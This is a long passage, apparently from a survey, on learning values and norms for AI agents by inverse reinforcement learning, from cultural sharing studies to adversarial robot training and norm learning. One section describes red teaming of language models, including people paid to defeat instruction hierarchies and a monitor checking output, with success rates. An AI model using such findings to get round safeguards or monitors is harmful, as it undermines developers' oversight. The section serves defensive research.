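The published paper adds a harder test of transfer. One agent starts with 5 units of money and another with 2. At each of 100 steps, both pay 1 or 2 units in expenses, and the first agent decides whether to donate a unit to the other. Both receive a salary from time to time, but the first agent's is much larger.

The researchers carried over two values from the kitchen. "Onions in pot" became "I have the resource", worth 1 at each step. "Other agent has onion" became "other agent has the resource", worth 0.08 or 0.27 depending on the group. They also added a penalty of 1 for running out of money.

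As a rough calculation, suppose a donated unit keeps the other agent solvent for one more step. If the donor later needs that unit, it spends a step with nothing, losing the reward of 1 and incurring the penalty of 1, a total loss of 2. Donating is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of needing the unit is below 4% (0.08 / 2) with the White group's values, or below 13.5% with the Latino group's. As expected, the agent with the Latino group's values donated more often, including when the researchers varied the expenses and the number of steps.

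The University of Washington describes this as a test of whether the agents had learned "a general set of values for altruism". However, the researchers decided by hand that an onion in another chef's kitchen corresponds to money in another agent's account. After that, the result followed largely from the difference between 0.08 and 0.27. The test shows that a learned reward, unlike a copied sequence of kitchen moves, can guide behaviour in a new task if someone supplies the right correspondence.

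It does not show that the agents donate as the participants would, because no people took part in the donation task. Oliveira and colleagues suggest running it with people, and say that a mismatch would mean the AI was "culturally misaligned". As a reason to expect a mismatch, they cite an earlier study by Lee Cronk, in which Maasai men played a trust game differently when the experimenter presented it in terms of a local tradition of gift-giving. If framing can change how people play the same game this much, a minute of cooking soup is a weak basis for predicting how they would donate.

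### What a group average hides

The difference between the groups is statistically reliable, but at 0.40 standard deviations in the preprint, it is small compared with the differences within them. Based on the published averages and spreads, group membership alone accounts for about 4% of the variance in sharing. According to a footnote in the preprint that the published version omits, gender, age, race and political orientation together explain only 8%. Using all four to predict how much a particular participant would share would be little more accurate than guessing the overall average.

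Some of the difference in the learned rewards may reflect gender rather than culture. Women made up 78% of the White group but only 52% of the Latino group, and men shared more than women in round 1. In the paper's supplement, Oliveira and colleagues report that gender had about twice as large an effect as cultural group. The groups still differed significantly after statistical adjustment for gender, age and politics. But the IRL algorithm learned from each group's trips without that adjustment, so the reward labelled "Latino" also reflects that group's higher proportion of men.

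The averages also don't show how sharing was distributed within each group. In both groups the standard deviation is larger than the average, which suggests that some people shared a lot and many shared little or nothing. For example, the White group would have the same average and standard deviation if 31% of its members had shared 0.45 onions per soup and the rest none, as would the Latino group if 42% had shared 0.57 and the rest none. If the real distributions looked like this, most members of each group never helped, while the agent trained on the group would represent someone who helps occasionally.

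A larger study shows how much information averaging can lose. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hausladen, Engel and Schubert, 2026) analysed 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people in *public goods games*. In each round, players choose how much of their money to put into a shared pot, which grows and is then divided equally. If there are four players and each receives 0.4 for every unit in the pot, contributing a unit leaves the contributor 0.6 worse off and the other three 1.2 better off in total. This is also an ethical task, though the participants were playing the game rather than teaching a machine.

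In these games, average contributions usually start well above zero and decline. The average can decline steadily even if nobody gradually becomes less generous, for example if ten players each contribute everything until they suddenly stop, each in a different round. Hausladen and colleagues found a group of players who did stop suddenly, at different points in the game. Others contributed almost nothing throughout, kept contributing at a high level, or reduced their contributions more slowly.

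Hausladen and colleagues' IRL method fits two rewards instead of assuming that each person has one fixed reward. The two can be interpreted as intentions to cooperate and to free-ride, and the method estimates how likely a player is to switch between them from one round to the next. It classified 21.4% of participants as "Switchers", who changed intention nearly half the time. The researchers see this as experimentation with different strategies. However, Switchers responded only weakly to what others contributed, so they look much like people who misunderstood the game and chose at random. They made up 41% of players in seven-round games and none in 30-round games. This would fit either explanation, because players might settle on a strategy or work out the rules as they play.

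Even these types are crude, since sorting players into six clusters explained only 29.5% of the variation in how they played the ten-round games. Using one reward per cultural group is cruder, because it treats a steady helper, a free-rider and someone who keeps changing their mind as noisy versions of the same person.

### Telling kindness from self-interest

An onion on the bridge does not reveal why the chef put it there. The chef might care about the other player, or might just enjoy answering calls for help. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, try to separate such explanations by giving agent i the reward

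Rᵢ = rᵢ + (λᵢ / (n − 1)) · Σ rₖ

Here rᵢ is what the agent wants for itself, n is the number of agents, and the sum adds up what each of the others wants. The altruism level λᵢ is 0 for an egoist and 1 for someone who gives the average welfare of the others as much weight as their own. A negative value describes someone who wants the others to do badly.

Watching one group is generally not enough to determine both r and λ. A chef who regularly passes onions to a colleague who wants to cook may like passing onions or may care about the colleague. Pairing the same chef with a colleague who has no use for onions would help distinguish these motives, because only a chef who likes passing onions would continue. Villin and Dimitrakakis proved that if each agent appears in two sufficiently different groups, an observer with enough data can determine every altruism level exactly and the agents' own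 rewards up to an added constant. The proof assumes noisily rational agents that have settled into a stable response to one another.

All the demonstrations in the experiments came from programs. In one experiment, three simulated chefs with slightly antisocial altruism levels worked in pairs. The best new method used recordings of all three pairs to learn what each chef wanted. The researchers could then replace one chef with an agent with any altruism level they chose. This agent's effect on its partner was close to that of an agent given the true rewards.

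With an existing method called MAMQL, raising the agent's intended altruism did not make its partner better off, and sometimes made things worse, because the agent was wrong about what its partner wanted. In a separate test on random games, a multi-agent version of AIRL had an error of 3.3 in estimating altruism, on a scale where random guessing scores 1, compared with 0.02 for the best new method. The comparison was uneven because AIRL saw only one group of agents and the new method saw four, but even with one group the new method's error was 0.35.

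This work gives a useful criticism of the onion experiment. Every participant faced the same program in the same position, so the recordings can't show whether the value of 0.27 represents concern for the other chef. But the formula assumes that agents know what the others want and have the same altruism level whoever they are with, which may not be true of people. Some participants shared about twice as much after receiving help, which suggests that altruism can change within a few minutes.

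### Asking people what respect means

Another way to learn why a person helps is to ask them. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system that learns a separate reward for each person through conversation. In their main study, 21 people defined "respectful" behaviour for an agent on a small grid of apples and rubbish. The agent earned rewards for picking apples and shared the grid with three other agents, each of which owned an orchard. It could therefore earn rewards at another agent's expense by taking its apples, although the other agents were only programs.

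The conversation went through these steps:

1. *Critique.* The system showed the participant recordings chosen to differ from one another, and asked whether the agent was being respectful and why.
2. *Reflection.* A language model guessed which features the participant was using and suggested others. The participant said whether these mattered and could revise their definition.
3. *Follow-up.* The system asked about the recording that the model was least sure how to label.
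4. *Judgement.* The model used the whole conversation to label new recordings as respectful or disrespectful.

Participants meant quite different things by the word. They used 12 features between them, and only two participants used exactly the same set. One person considered only whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, while three others used seven features each. Some features concerned the order of events, such as collecting rubbish before apples. When everyone labelled the same 50 recordings, their agreement was 0.336 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

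The personal reward models predicted their owners' labels with 68% accuracy, averaged over respectful and disrespectful cases so that guessing would score 50%. A similar system without the reflective conversation scored 59%, as did small neural networks trained separately on 30 labelled examples from each person, whereas the conversation used only four. A single network trained on everyone's labels had 21 times as much data as each personal network but scored 48%, no better than guessing, which can happen when people disagree this much about what a word means.

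Pooling people's examples did little harm in a second study, in which nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in unavoidable accidents. Their agreement was higher, at 0.460. One network trained on all nine people's examples, 30 from each, scored 77%, while personal networks of the same kind scored 79%. The conversational models scored 65%. Conversation was most useful when people disagreed and had given few examples.

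The conversation also led several participants to revise their idea of respect, after the language model suggested something they had not considered. This may be a benefit, since few people have already defined what respect means for an apple-picking robot. But the participants labelled the test recordings after the conversation, so some of the system's advantage could come from having influenced the views it then had to predict. Blair and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted labels, not how an agent trained on these rewards would behave.

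### Two raters and a swerving car

Giving ratings takes less effort than having a conversation. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, used ratings to train an agent that takes over a self-driving car when it can no longer brake in time. The agent can stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. The researchers wrote 200 such scenarios and a codebook giving the correct action under each of two ethical theories. The utilitarian answer was whichever action killed or injured the fewest people. The answer they called Kantian was always to stay on course, so it was useful only for checking that the training worked.

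People then compared pairs of outcomes and chose the more ethically appropriate one in each pair. A reward model learned from these comparisons, and its output made up 70% of the agent's reward. The remaining 30% came from fixed safety rules.

The agent trained this way chose the utilitarian answer in only 42.5% of test scenarios, compared with 90.3% when trained without the human ratings. Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters preferred inaction or self-sacrifice to steering harm towards someone else, and that the agent faithfully learned this preference. They see this as learning ethics "as humans live it" rather than as philosophers define it.

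Two raters are limited evidence for that conclusion. The researchers recruited them from a college population and chose them for having no training in either theory. Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge that their findings are about this particular pair. The agent's mistakes also don't fit the explanation well. A reluctance to redirect harm should apply equally in both directions, but the agent swerved right in some scenarios and never swerved left, which was the correct answer in half of the 200 scenarios. An agent that always swerved left would have been right more often than this one.

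A technical failure is at least as plausible. The paper's training curves show the learned reward levelling off while the agent's real performance kept falling, which Mbrice and colleagues describe as the reward model overfitting to noise in the ratings. That description conflicts with their claim that the model learned the raters' preferences faithfully. A more direct test would be to count how often the raters preferred a left swerve when it saved the most people.

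The 90.3% accuracy is also less impressive than it looks, because it is the highest reached during training and the agent's reward already reflected the outcomes that the codebook uses to define the right answer. The experiment does show that adding human ratings can make an agent deviate from a written standard.

### Conduct, conversation and ratings compared

These methods collect different kinds of evidence about the same person. Suppose an operator wants the delivery robot to treat people at bus stops well. Recordings of the operator's trips would show how many extra moves they are willing to make to avoid pushing past someone. In conversation, the operator could explain that prams need more room than adults, or that an urgent delivery of medicine is an exception. If the operator only compared pairs of trips, the robot would learn which trips they preferred but would have to infer why.

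The onion game was the only one of the three experiments in which participants had to give something up to be considerate. They sacrificed points under time pressure, without having to describe or defend their values. Blair and colleagues' participants gave reasons, including conditions and exceptions that would be hard to infer from a few recordings, but they gave up nothing by holding the agent to a high standard. The two raters of the swerving car also gave up nothing, and they gave no reasons for their choices, which is partly why it is so hard to tell whether the agent learned a moral preference or an error.

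What people approve of can differ from what they would choose for themselves. Mbrice and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Bonnefon and colleagues, in which people in the abstract favoured cars that minimise casualties but resisted the idea when it applied to themselves or their families. A machine that learned from those people's judgements could therefore end up with different values from one that learned from their driving.

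Blair and colleagues compared conversation with plain labelling by the same people, but none of these experiments compared what people say or choose for an agent with what they do themselves when being considerate means giving something up. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of the difference between the three experiments comes from the method. To find out, researchers could have the same participants play the kitchen game, explain when a chef ought to share, and compare recordings of other chefs. They could then test which of the three resulting rewards best predicts what the participants do in a new kitchen, and which produces an agent whose behaviour the participants endorse.

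## People as adversaries

Nobody in the experiments on moral behaviour was trying to make the machine fail, but robots in public places do meet people who try. *Robot Learning via Human Adversarial Games* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2019) cites several studies in which people, especially children, obstructed or even abused robots.

IRL has contributed little to this problem, and AIRL doesn't address it despite its name. Two formal models extend IRL to adversarial settings, but they have been studied through proofs and simulations, without human participants. In the experiments where people did oppose a machine, researchers trained the machine by other methods.

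### Tasks chosen by an adversary

In the model that Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) call *repeated IRL*, a machine does a series of tasks for the same person. Each task has its own reward R, which the machine knows, such as points for parking a car. The person also has concerns that apply to every task, such as courtesy to pedestrians. These form a second part of the reward, θ, which the machine doesn't know. The machine's goal is to maximise θ + R. Amin and colleagues say θ might include moral and legal principles.

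Each round has up to four steps:

1. *An adversary sets the task*, choosing both the surroundings and R.
2. *The machine proposes a policy* for it.
3. *The person checks the policy*, and says nothing if it falls short of the best one by no more than a tolerance ε.
4. *Otherwise the person demonstrates* the best behaviour, and the round counts as a mistake.

The adversary is a way of assuming the worst about which tasks will come up. The person in the model is an honest teacher.

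Suppose our delivery robot knows only that the penalty w for pushing into someone is between 0 and 10. It acts on the midpoint, 5. The adversary picks a street where the detour takes three extra moves, so the robot goes round. An operator whose penalty is 2 corrects the robot by demonstrating driving through instead. The correction rules out at least everything above 5, so the robot next acts on 2.5.

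With several unknown numbers, the machine keeps an ellipsoid of possible values and acts on its centre. Each correction cuts the ellipsoid in half, and the machine draws the smallest new ellipsoid around the half that remains. The new ellipsoid also takes in some values that the cut had ruled out, so progress is slower when there are more unknowns. If d is the number of unknowns, each between −1 and 1, then

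mistakes ≤ 2d(d + 1) · ln(4√d / ε)

With ten unknowns and ε at 0.1, the machine makes at most about 1,065 mistakes, however many tasks it faces. Halving ε adds only about 150 to this limit, but doubling the number of unknowns raises it to about 4,360. An adversary can force any algorithm to make mistakes at least in proportion to d · log(1/ε), where d is the number of unknowns, so some growth with d is unavoidable. If the machine could choose the tasks, a number of demonstrations proportional to log(1/ε) would be enough, since a well-designed task can test every unknown at once.

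The limit holds against any adversary because the machine learns about θ from the tasks it gets wrong. If an adversary set the same task forever, the machine would learn nothing new about θ, but it could copy the first correction and make no more mistakes. To cause more mistakes, the adversary has to set unfamiliar tasks, and every mistake on one of these shrinks the ellipsoid.

The guarantee leaves a gap for ethical behaviour because it limits the number of mistakes but not when they happen. A robot could behave well for years and then go wrong the first time it meets a wheelchair user. The guarantee also relies on the operator noticing mistakes. Amin and colleagues suggest that a policy shouldn't count as a mistake if the operator doesn't realise it is worse than the best one. That is reasonable when only the operator's own preferences are at stake, but much less so when the robot has injured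 a bystander the operator never saw.

The person's demonstrations also have to be optimal, and in the basic version the person has to show a complete policy. In a more practical version, the person demonstrates single trips, each starting where the machine went wrong. The limit on mistakes then grows by a factor on the order of 1/ε², because single trips are noisier evidence.

### An opponent who hides its aims

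*Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) makes the adversary a player in the game. The model has nearly the same components as CIRL, but one player's gain is the other's loss. An attacker knows θ, which now describes what the attacker wants, and a defender has to work it out. The motivating example is computer security, where a defender may not know whether an intruder wants to get payment details or disrupt machinery.

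| | CIRL | Non-cooperative IRL |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Shared | Exactly opposed |
| Who knows θ | The person | The attacker |
| Effect of revealing θ | Helps both players, so the person has a reason to teach | Helps the defender, so the attacker has a reason to mislead |
| What the learner does with θ | Tries to bring about what it rewards | Tries to prevent it |
| How to solve the game | Plan for both players as if one coordinator directed them | Find policies that hold up against the other player's best reply |

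The opposed rewards make the defender's inference harder. The robot's updates in CIRL depend on how likely each action is under each θ, but the defender doesn't have these probabilities because an attacker won't disclose its strategy. Zhang and colleagues address this by constructing a second, artificial game, in which the defender keeps one number for each possible θ and can update these numbers from the attacker's actions alone. Their algorithm finds approximate solutions for both players.

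In a small example, a guard watches a museum and a gallery, and on each of two nights the guard and a thief choose which one to go to. Robbing the museum is worth θ to the thief, and robbing the gallery is worth 1 − θ. Either is worth half as much if the guard is there. A guard who relies on records of past thefts estimates that θ is 1/3 and goes to the gallery both nights. But the thief's preferences have changed, and θ is now 2/3, so the thief robs the unguarded museum twice and gains 4/3 in total.

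A guard who ignores the records tosses a coin on the first night. The thief goes to the museum and gains 1/2 on average. The guard infers that the thief prefers the museum and goes there on the second night, so the thief gains only 1/3 that night, for a total of 5/6.

This calculation assumes that the thief does not try to mislead the guard. Against the same guard, a thief who began with the gallery would gain only 1/4 on the first night, but the guard would then protect the gallery and leave the museum open. The thief would gain 2/3 there, for a total of 11/12. The thief therefore gains more by misleading the guard, though the guard still loses less than by trusting the old records. The advantage of starting afresh also depends on the records being wrong. If θ were still 1/3, a guard who trusted them would lose only 2/3.

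Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations on random networks, in which an intruder advances step by step and the defender chooses which steps to block. Both players were programs. The intruder earned less on average against a defender that learned during the game than against one that relied on past data. They suggest that an attacker can mislead for only a limited time before it has to pursue its real goal. However, the defender's past data generally pointed to the wrong goal, which gave learning during the game an advantage in the comparison.

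Unlike CIRL, this method is no use for giving a machine values, because the machine learns what somebody wants in order to stop them from getting it. The method also assumes that every gain for one side is a loss for the other, which is too strong an assumption for most encounters on a pavement. A delivery robot that assumed this about a commuter who only wanted to get past would have a reason to block them.

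### Pulling objects out of a robot's grip

Grasping is a good test of whether an adversary can improve learning, because a robot can lift an object with a poor grip and wrongly count this as a success. In *Supervision via Competition*, Pinto, Davidson and Gupta (2016) used a robot as the adversary. After one arm of a physical robot had lifted an object, the adversary tried to dislodge it, at first by shaking that arm and later in training by snatching at the object with the other arm. One neural network learned to grip while another learned to dislodge.

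The robot then tried to grasp ten new objects, ten times each. It succeeded in 82% of attempts, compared with 68% for a robot trained on more grasps but without an adversary. With a deliberately weakened grip, the figures were 65% and 47%. But training with an adversary lowered success with a hand tool from ten out of ten to six.

Duan and colleagues replaced the adversary with people. They recruited 25 participants, 21 of them men, and assigned five to each of five objects. A simulated robot looked at the object from above and chose where and at what angle to grip it. If the robot lifted it, the participant used the keyboard to pull the object in one of six directions. The researchers told participants to make the robot fail as often as possible but didn't tell them it was learning. Each session lasted about ten minutes.

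The researchers set the reward by hand, with no IRL:

- 0 if the robot failed to lift the object
- 1 if it lifted the object and kept hold of it
- 1 − α if the person pulled the object away

The number α sets how much a defeat matters. Afterwards, each trained robot made 50 attempts without the participant, and a random force pulled at the object after each grasp. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the robot still held the object:

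| Object | Trained against a person | Trained against a program | Trained alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 40% | 38% | 4% |
| T-shape | 47% | 54% | 34% |
| Half-nut | 36% | 38% | 36% |
| Round nut | 46% | 50% | 40% |
| Stick | 67% | 54% | 18% |
| Average | 47% | 47% | 26% |

Before the random pull, the average success rates were 67%, 59% and 47%. Training against a person was significantly better than training alone, and most of the gain came from the bottle and the stick. A robot can easily lift these two with an unstable grip, so training alone did little to encourage a better one. An adversary made no difference for the half-nut, whose curved edges are easy to hold securely.

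Duan and colleagues expected people to be better adversaries than the program, but found no significant difference. The study had little ability to detect one, because it included only one training run per object with the program as adversary. The test also used random forces, so it doesn't show how the robot would perform against another determined person.

### What makes an adversary useful

The stick gave people an advantage over the program. Several of the robot's grips failed only when the stick was pulled along its length. People could see this from the stick's shape and the gripper's position, and some succeeded on their first try. The program had no information about shapes or forces, and many of its pulls had no effect, so the robot learned little from them. With the bottle, a pull in almost any direction worked, so understanding the object was no advantage.

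People also depart from their instructions. One participant noticed that some pulls were difficult for the robot and stopped using them, apparently to help it. This deprived the robot of the examples it most needed.

In a further test with all five objects in random positions, one of the researchers acted as the adversary for 200 grasps. The robot then succeeded in 52% of attempts without random forces and 34% with them, compared with 28% and 22% after training against the program. This suggests that a knowledgeable adversary helps more when the task is harder, although the test was a single run with someone who knew the system well.

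An adversary can also be too strong. It is useful only when good grips usually survive its pulls and bad ones usually don't. Suppose α is 0.5, and the robot is comparing a firm grip that survives 90% of pulls with a loose one that survives 30%. The firm grip earns 0.95 on average and the loose one 0.65, so the robot learns to prefer the firm one. If the person pulled hard enough to win every time, both grips would earn 0.5, and if the person never won, both would earn 1. In either case, the robot could not tell which grip was better.

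Both teams adjusted the contest to stay in this range. Duan and colleagues fixed the force for each object so that it would dislodge an unstable grip but not a firm one. Pinto and colleagues had to help the adversary by reducing the robot's grip force during training from 35 newtons to 7. Even so, shaking dislodged only about a fifth of the objects the robot had lifted. Repeated IRL doesn't need this balance because the person responds to every mistake by demonstrating what the machine should have done, whereas a robot that loses its grip learns only that this grip failed.

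A more recent method uses two people to supply the missing demonstrations. In *Adversarial Data Collection*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025) had one person steer a robot arm while another interfered, for instance by moving a piece of fruit just before the arm reached it or changing the instruction halfway through. The recordings showed how to recover from such disruptions. A robot trained on them succeeded in 89% of attempts, averaged over tests with and without interference, compared with 24% for one trained on a similar amount of ordinary recordings. A robot trained on a fifth of the new recordings succeeded in 65%. The tests used the same kinds of interference as the training, which helps explain the size of the gap.

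How much interference is too much depends partly on the learner. A smaller model trained on disturbed demonstrations also became more robust, but its gripper wavered when the object's height changed. Huang and colleagues attribute the wavering partly to the difficulty of judging depth and partly to the model being too small for such varied and inconsistent behaviour.

The recordings were used for direct imitation, but similar ones could also be useful for IRL, because demonstrations under varied conditions reduce ambiguity about the reward. For example, if someone kept stepping into a delivery robot's path, the robot's operator would have to show how long a detour they would accept to avoid a collision.

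### Adversaries and ethical behaviour

None of the grasping tasks had ethical content. In one that did, their reward would be dangerous because it gives the robot a higher score whenever the person fails. A delivery robot trained this way against children who block its path would learn to do whatever gets it past them, including pushing them, unless the reward also penalised pushing. Similarly, Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, found that training a language-model agent against scripted adversaries made its choices more robust only when combined with a moral reward. With a random reward, the agent remained about as vulnerable as it was with no training at all.

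Developers of language models also use human adversaries, who try to provoke harmful answers so that developers can find and correct the model's failures. This practice is called *red teaming*. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), the model gave two answers at a time, and participants chose the more harmful one. As in RLHF, the researchers trained a reward model on these choices and used its scores to make the language model safer.

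The method needs participants to oppose the model when they choose what to write, but it also needs honest labels. If the labels came from someone as hostile as the simulated judge in the tests of MORAL, the reward model would learn to favour harm. The grasping experiment had a similar safeguard, since the participants controlled the pulling but the researchers controlled the reward. An adversary can therefore be useful without wanting to help the machine, as long as somebody else decides what counts as a failure.

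Developers can also repeat the process. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes a "break-fix" cycle for Microsoft's Phi-3 models, in which a team independent of the safety trainers probed the models and developers used its findings to help decide where to focus further training. The team imitated both ordinary users and people trying to get round the safeguards. Its categories of harm did not necessarily match those in the training data, so it could find problems that the trainers had not thought of.

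*IH-Challenge* (2026) measured how well a trained model stands up to people who are paid to defeat it. Its training tasks teach a model which instruction to follow when instructions conflict, for example when a user asks for something the developer has forbidden. The researchers hired 127 people in the United States and offered bounties for success, usually $510 for each pairing of a system with a type of task. The participants could refine their approach after each failure:

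| System | Tasks on which people succeeded | Average attempts per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 36.2% | 33 |
| GPT-5-Mini after training | 11.7% | 52 |
| The trained model with a monitor checking its output | 7.1% | 43 |

Training cut people's success rate by about two thirds, even though they tried harder against the trained model. This is good evidence that training can help against motivated people, but the test used the same family of tasks as the training, so it may overstate the protection on other tasks. The study also used the participants to measure the effect of training, so the results don't show how much a model gains from training on failures that people find.

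The link to ethics is indirect here too. A model that reliably puts the developer's instructions first is harder for a malicious user to misuse, but it will treat people only as well as those instructions require. If a delivery company told its robot to ignore pedestrians, this robustness would make it harder for anyone else to override that instruction.

Programs can generate hostile tests much more cheaply than people. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) reports that researchers nevertheless considered human input indispensable, because automated methods had limited creativity and coverage. People also have blind spots, which depend on who they are. According to *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), institutions in the Global North create the overwhelming majority of AI datasets, including those for red teaming, with little input from the Global South or marginalised communities.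 Their choices about which harms to include affect what developers later count as safe. For example, testers who have never used a wheelchair might spend weeks provoking a delivery robot without checking whether it blocks ramps.

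## Whether conduct can reveal what is right

Testers can identify a machine's failures only against a standard that somebody has already chosen, and IRL takes that standard from people's behaviour. Stuart Russell and others proposed that machines could learn human values this way. In response, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) argue in *Value Alignment or Misalignment* that behaviour alone cannot teach a machine ethics, partly because people often behave badly and partly because reward functions cannot express every norm.

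### A driver who speeds

A machine that learns by watching people behave badly will learn to behave badly too. Arnold and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated shopper who can buy or steal a trinket that costs 30 dollars but is worth 60 to the shopper. Buying it leaves the shopper 30 dollars ahead. Stealing it is worth 60, minus 100 if the shopper is caught, so the shopper does better on average by stealing whenever the chance of getting caught is below 30%, and an IRL algorithm that watches this shopper will learn to steal.

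The shopper has no scruples for the algorithm to miss, but many people fall short of standards they sincerely hold. Suppose a driver believes that nobody should break the speed limit, yet speeds on 90% of trips to work. Speeding saves a minute, which is worth 1 point to the driver, and w is the penalty for speeding. Under the noisy-rationality model with β at 1,

0.9 = 1 / (1 + exp(−(1 − w)))

so w is 1 − ln 9, or about −1.2. A negative penalty is a bonus. The algorithm concludes that the driver values speeding for its own sake, and a car that maximises this reward will speed even when it saves no time. More recordings would make the estimate more precise but no closer to what the driver believes. Assuming a less rational driver makes it worse. If β is 0.5, the estimate falls to −3.4, because a clumsier driver would need a stronger liking for speed to choose it so consistently.

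The philosopher David Hume is known for arguing that no statement about what is the case can by itself establish what ought to be. A designer can accept this and still use IRL by adding the premise that the machine should act on the values these people's behaviour reveals. In this case the driver would reject that premise.

Cooperation offers a partial answer, because a person who is teaching can act against habit. But CIRL does not specify whether θ represents what the person wants or what the person approves of. If θ represents a driver's desire to go fast, a cooperative driver will teach the car to speed. If it represents the standard the driver endorses on reflection, a driver who usually speeds can demonstrate keeping to the limit, but the car needs a way to distinguish demonstrations from ordinary trips.

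Suppose the driver's real standard is a penalty of 3, and the car is deciding between that and −1.2. One lesson at the limit favours the real standard by about nine to one, but each ordinary trip above the limit favours −1.2 by between seven and eight to one, so two ordinary trips outweigh the lesson. The driver therefore needs a way to tell the car to ignore the daily commute, and the basic CIRL game does not provide one.

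AIRL has no comparable answer, because it reproduces a demonstrator's lapses along with the good habits. If a car learned from a driver who sometimes speeds, then even if it kept to the limit at first, it would receive more reward for speeding until it sped as often as the driver does. Fitting the recordings better would only make the car copy the driver more accurately, speeding included.

Designers using either method can choose more careful drivers, but they then need a standard for choosing them. Taylor Olson, a researcher at Northwestern University, argues that a system that learns norms purely from evidence about people has to "get lucky with ethical inputs". People's judgements can also mislead a system, as when the two raters taught a car a different ethic from the one intended.

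### Duties that depend on the past

Even a perfectly behaved demonstrator may follow norms that a reward function cannot express. Kasenberg's (2017) blog post *AI Ethics* gives the example of rent. Whether you owe it today depends on whether you have already paid this month. A reward function can account for the earlier payment only if the state includes it, and the same applies to lies and broken promises.

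Arnold and colleagues prove that a standard reward function cannot capture some norms when the state omits relevant history. Their example is abstract, but it fits a hospital robot that travels between an infectious ward and a disinfection room through a single corridor. The robot must go on to disinfect itself if it has come from the ward, and must go to the ward if it has just disinfected itself. Suppose the state records only the robot's location, so it is the same in the corridor in both cases. Every standard reward function then has a best policy that always makes the same choice there. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the robot would still go the wrong way at least half the time. No such reward can therefore single out the correct behaviour, however many demonstrations the robot sees.

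Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, tested a similar case involving consent. A simulated carer should provide care only if the patient's last signal was a request for it. An IRL algorithm learned from 30 demonstrations, each 30 steps long, by a program given this norm. In each of 500 trials, the resulting carer did the wrong thing in 30% to 70% of time steps, either neglecting a patient who wanted care or giving care without consent.

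In this case, IRL could learn the norm if the state also recorded whether the patient currently consents. Kasenberg and colleagues left this fact out deliberately, so their experiment shows what happens when a designer misses a relevant fact, but not how often designers would miss one. They argue that knowing in advance which facts an unknown norm depends on is "virtually equivalent to knowing the norm". Recording the robot's whole history would void AIRL's guarantee. It would also stop the robot from generalising, because the robot would never be in the same state twice.

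Neither variant of IRL avoids this problem. CIRL assumes that θ is fixed, so a robot that treated the patient's wishes as part of θ would interpret a yes in the morning and a no at noon as conflicting evidence about a single wish. CIRL does at least let the person repeat an instruction while the robot is working. AIRL's classifier examines one step at a time, and a single step of giving care looks the same with or without consent.

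### Learning a norm instead of a reward

An alternative is to learn the norm itself. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, express norms in *linear temporal logic*, which adds terms such as "always", "next", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. The carer's norm would be that the carer always provides care once the patient consents, until the patient withdraws consent, and then provides none until the patient consents again. An engineer can read and correct this norm. A program can also translate it into a simple mechanism that stores only as much of the past as the norm requires, which here is whether the patient last gave or withdrew consent.

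The learning algorithm looks for a short formula that the demonstrator obeys much better than an agent acting at random would. It measures disobedience by the *violation cost*, which is the smallest number of time steps one would have to delete to make the formula true, with later steps counting for less. If a carer neglects a consenting patient for three steps and otherwise follows the norm, the cost is at most 3. A formula that is always true does not explain the demonstrator's behaviour, because random behaviour satisfies it equally well.

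Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the method on two small tasks without ethical content, using programs as demonstrators. In one, an agent kept trying to reach a good state, although each attempt had only a 1% chance of success. When the algorithm analysed only what happened, it usually inferred a rule that nothing could satisfy, but when it analysed the agent's choices, it found the correct rule in all 20 runs. This partly answers another concern of Arnold and colleagues, that judging an action requires knowing the intention behind it, because the algorithm identified an aim that the agent almost never achieved.

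The other task involved a vacuum-cleaning robot, and the choice-based version took about nine hours. It never settled on the robot's rule, which was to keep vacuuming until the room was clean. Simpler rules, such as one requiring the room to be clean at all times, led to the same behaviour. Norms can therefore be ambiguous in much the same way as rewards. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that ordinary IRL could handle both tasks and would probably be faster.

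Learning norms doesn't separate habit from principle either. The algorithm might learn the rule "always drive above the limit" from the speeding driver. But an engineer would notice this rule and could delete it, whereas a weight of −1.2 in a long list of numbers is easier to overlook.

*Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2023) later combined logic and rewards. It starts with a written specification of a task's goals and uses it to assess both the demonstrators' and the learner's behaviour. In simulated robot manipulation, this greatly reduced the number of demonstrations needed. Using the method for an ethical task would require someone to first write a specification of that task's goals.

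### Norms that apply only sometimes

Norms also depend on context. A household robot should respect privacy when it enters a bathroom, but the same norm does not apply in the kitchen. In 2020, Guo, Wang and colleagues, in *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*, adapted IRL to learn when each norm applies. Their method gives the task one reward function and each norm another. A neural network looks at the state s and the context c and decides how much each reward should count:

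R(s, c) = φ₀(s, c) · R₀(s) + φ₁(s, c) · R₁(s) + …

R₀ is the reward for the task, the other R's are the rewards for the norms, and the φ's add up to 1. In one version, the robot follows only the reward with the largest φ. The algorithm learns the rewards and the network together from demonstrations.

In one simulation, a robot waiter had to cross a party to reach the kitchen, going to guests who wanted something and not disturbing those who didn't. Each extra guest doubles the number of combinations of who wants service, which reaches 1,024 with ten guests, but the number of reward functions grows only in proportion to the number of guests, which keeps the calculation manageable. After training on 500 demonstrations, the waiter behaved much like the demonstrator. In a second simulation, a supply car had to help a marathon runner who stopped for a break but keep away when the runner only passed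 by. With five supply points, the new method learned to do both, while a standard Bayesian IRL method did not.

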